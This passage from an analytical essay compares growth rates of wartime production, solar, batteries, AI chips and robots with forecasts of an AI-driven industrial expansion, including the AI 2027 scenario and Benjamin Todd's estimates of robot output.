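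To grow faster than the solar industry did, a self-sufficient economy would need automation to speed growth more than self-sufficiency slows it. Binder's calculations include both effects, since in them every industry supplies every other. For an economy that runs on solar panels and batteries, with factories working around the clock, he gets a doubling time of 1.5 years before accounting for construction delays and consumption. Module production doubled about that fast during the first polysilicon shortage, with human workers and a great deal of help from the rest of the economy.

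Some models of full automation give slower growth than doubling every year. 80,000 Hours cites a standard growth model in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. At that rate, the economy would double every 2.6 years, about as fast as the world's installed solar capacity was growing in 2025.

### Wartime factories, batteries, AI chips and robots

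Energy researchers already treat war production as a separate, faster benchmark. Carbon Brief's *Can 'green hydrogen' grow fast enough for 1.5C?* describes a study of electrolysers, which use electricity to split hydrogen from water. If electrolyser capacity grew as fast as wind and solar have, green hydrogen would supply less than 1 percent of the world's final energy until 2035. If it grew as fast as American military equipment did in the Second World War, it would meet ambitious targets, but this would require rapid and demanding government action.

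The table compares some of these expansions with solar. The wartime and robot figures come from Epoch AI, and the AI chip figure comes from 80,000 Hours.

| Expansion | Output multiplied each year by | Doubling time | Starting point and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 | 8 months | existing industry plus converted factories; a few years |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.5 | 6 months | converted car factories; a few years |
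| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.7 | 5 months | almost no industry; about four years |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7 | 16 months | flat output before the war |
| AI chips, measured in computing power | 2.6 | 9 months | three years |
| Humanoid robots | 4.0 | 6 months | a few hundred a year in 2022; three years |
| Four-legged robots | 2.3 | 10 months | a few thousand a year in 2022; three years |
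| Industrial robot arms | 1.1 | 8 years | a large industry since the 1990s |
| TOPCon solar cells, 2021–2024 | 4.0 | 6 months | 8 GW; three years; replaced older cells |
| Solar installations, 2007–2011 | 1.9 | 13 months | 2.5 GW; four years; many idle factories |

Every expansion in the table that was faster than a yearly doubling started small, took over existing factories or customers, or lasted only a few years. Most did more than one of these. None shows a large industry doubling every year for a decade by building new factories.

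The wartime growth rates also look less extreme over a longer period. American factories built roughly 6,000 aircraft of all kinds in 1939 and 96,000 in 1944, an average growth rate of about 75 percent a year. Synthetic rubber is the closest wartime parallel to polysilicon because it also needed new chemical plants. Building that industry from almost nothing took four years, even with ample government money and wartime urgency.

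TOPCon cells are the solar industry's own case of rapid replacement, and their output grew nearly as fast as American tank production.

80,000 Hours bases its estimate for AI chips on the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre business, which more than doubled in each of three years. Chips also provided over 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year, so the computing power sold grew by a factor of more than 2.6 a year (2 × 1.3). The 30 percent comes from better designs, not factory growth. Revenue can also rise because of higher prices, and chip plants can switch production lines from other products to AI chips. Still, the example shows how fast sales can grow when customers will buy almost everything a manufacturer can make. Solar module makers have rarely had such demand.

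Batteries have also grown quickly without doubling every year. The power rating of China's grid storage, not counting pumped hydro, rose by 63 percent in the year to September 2026. Battery factories now make about 2 TWh of storage a year.

Epoch AI finds that in the most comparable cases, a sudden surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter production, for example, was growing 1.25-fold a year before the surge and 2.8-fold afterwards. Solar installations have grown 1.38-fold a year since 2000. Applying the same multipliers gives 1.9 to 3.0, so a wartime level of demand might make installations double every year or grow even faster. Starting from the slower growth of 2025, the range is 1.6 to 2.6. This is a rough guide based on a handful of cases. Governments at war could also take factories and materials from other industries, but solar could do that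 for only a few doublings before it needed more copper and glass than the world produces, as the example in the previous section showed.

### Conversion at five times wartime speed

*AI 2027* builds on the wartime comparison. In the Second World War, governments had car factories make planes and tanks, took raw materials away from consumer goods and rerouted transport. In the scenario, superintelligent AI organises a similar switch to robot production, about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this a reasonable guess for a million superintelligences, taking bottlenecks into account. They add that they are very uncertain, and they don't derive the figure.

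The scenario's conversion speed can be read as fitting five years of wartime growth into one. At the rate for American fighter planes, output would multiply by 2.8⁵ = 172 in a year, doubling every seven weeks. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and growth from that level would reach the scenario's million a month in about 15 months. Epoch AI's illustrative forecast has production at 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, which would shorten the climb to just under ten months. That is close to the scenario's schedule, so its robot numbers follow from the conversion speed if manufacturers can get the parts.

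Refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months today. Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville took eight to ten months to switch from petrol to electric cars. At five times the speed, a refit would take five to nine weeks.

Precision gearboxes would probably be harder to scale up than factory buildings. Epoch AI calculates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, which 40,000 construction workers could build. With people in charge and a surge in demand, Epoch AI thinks gearbox output could rise 10- to 30-fold by the end of 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. *AI 2027* reaches a similar number two years earlier.

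Conversion can also happen only once. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect trade with the human economy to help enormously while the robot economy is young and there is plenty of old equipment to cannibalise. They expect the robots to need more than people can supply later on, but by then they expect AI to have found new mines, some on the seabed, and better ways to process ore. The fivefold figure is therefore relevant to how soon the robot economy gets started, but it is not evidence that the economy can keep doubling every year.

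### A billion robots from car factories

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates robot production by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If half of that capacity could be converted to make 80-kilogram robots, factories could produce about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks they might reach that rate in less than five years. Without the car factories, reaching a billion by doubling every year from 10,000 robots would take 17 years. He guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times as fast as anything in history.

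Going from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years requires tenfold growth every year. In the comments on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd concedes that wartime manufacturers didn't quite grow that fast, but agrees that superintelligence might plausibly add a fivefold speed-up. He was replying to a commenter who expects a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence.

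Other readers doubted that weight is the right measure, because a robot has many more motors and joints than a car. Todd accepted that this might double the difficulty but said his figures were accurate only to within an order of magnitude. He also passed on a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's present lithium production. That seems too high, because if each robot had a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, a billion of them would need 2 terawatt-hours of batteries, about what factories now make in a year.

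Maintenance could be a larger problem. Todd assumed that a robot would last three years and that its repairs would cost about as much as the robot itself. He expected repair shops to become as common as those for cars. One reader replied that a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and might need repairs costing 220 percent of its price. If robots needed that much repair, their lifetime cost would be about 60 percent higher than Todd assumed, which would slow the expansion but not stop it.

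A reader of Todd's newsletter objected that the bottleneck is usually the supply and flow of materials, and rarely the factories. The solar record supports this, since cell and module lines stood idle in 2007 for lack of silicon. An AI planner might foresee such a shortage and order chemical plants earlier to make the silicon, but it would still have to wait for them to be built.

All of this assumes that people want the robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility Robotics has a factory in Oregon able to build more than 10,000 humanoids a year but expected to ship only "hundreds" in 2025. Todd's estimate is for robots that can replace workers. Until such robots exist, humanoid makers are in much the same position as solar manufacturers in 2024, with capacity far above demand.

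### Objections to the pace of construction

One reader of *AI 2040* worried that its growth depends on many things going right together. Investors would have to keep funding data centres until AI earned enough to justify them, and shortages of power, memory chips and chip-making equipment could not last for years. Robots would also have to learn to build power stations, mines and chip plants reliably. A defender of the scenario replied that these bottlenecks already slow growth but aren't severe enough to rule out the scenario's growth rates. The defender also argued that the risks are linked, because companies close to automating AI research are probably close to building capable robots too.

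The reader with industrial experience was not convinced by that link. This reader wrote that even a basic job such as folding sheet metal is extremely difficult for machine learning, and that factories are full of such jobs. Permits, raw materials and logistics would add years even on very aggressive assumptions.

In his essay, Binder answers the point about skill by arguing that an AI that could do every remote job, including mechanical engineering, would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to operate machines. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so he thinks machines have long been capable of skilled work and have lacked only a competent controller. This is persuasive if AI can do every remote job, but it doesn't apply to delays from permits and deliveries.

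Binder argues that slow adoption would at worst postpone an industrial explosion. He considers a few more years unimportant because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is right for a one-time delay, such as a long dispute over whether to allow robot factories, but a delay that recurs with every new generation of factories also lowers the growth rate. By the formula given earlier, an economy that could otherwise double every year would take 1.6 years to double if each round of equipment sat idle for a year before starting work.

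Building faster also costs more. Forethought notes that doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks, which would be very expensive and probably require much better technology. It expects this extra cost to become small at a doubling time of about two years, which is close to the solar industry's long-run average.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant expects that going from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots will take 10 to 20 years. The participant compares them to Waymo's driverless taxis, which work but will take years to spread because of factories and regulators. Starting from 10,000 robots, reaching 100 million in 20 years would require growth of 58 percent a year, and reaching a billion in 10 years would require 216 percent. Even the slower of these rates,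 from a sceptical forecast, is faster than solar's growth over the first 25 years of the century.
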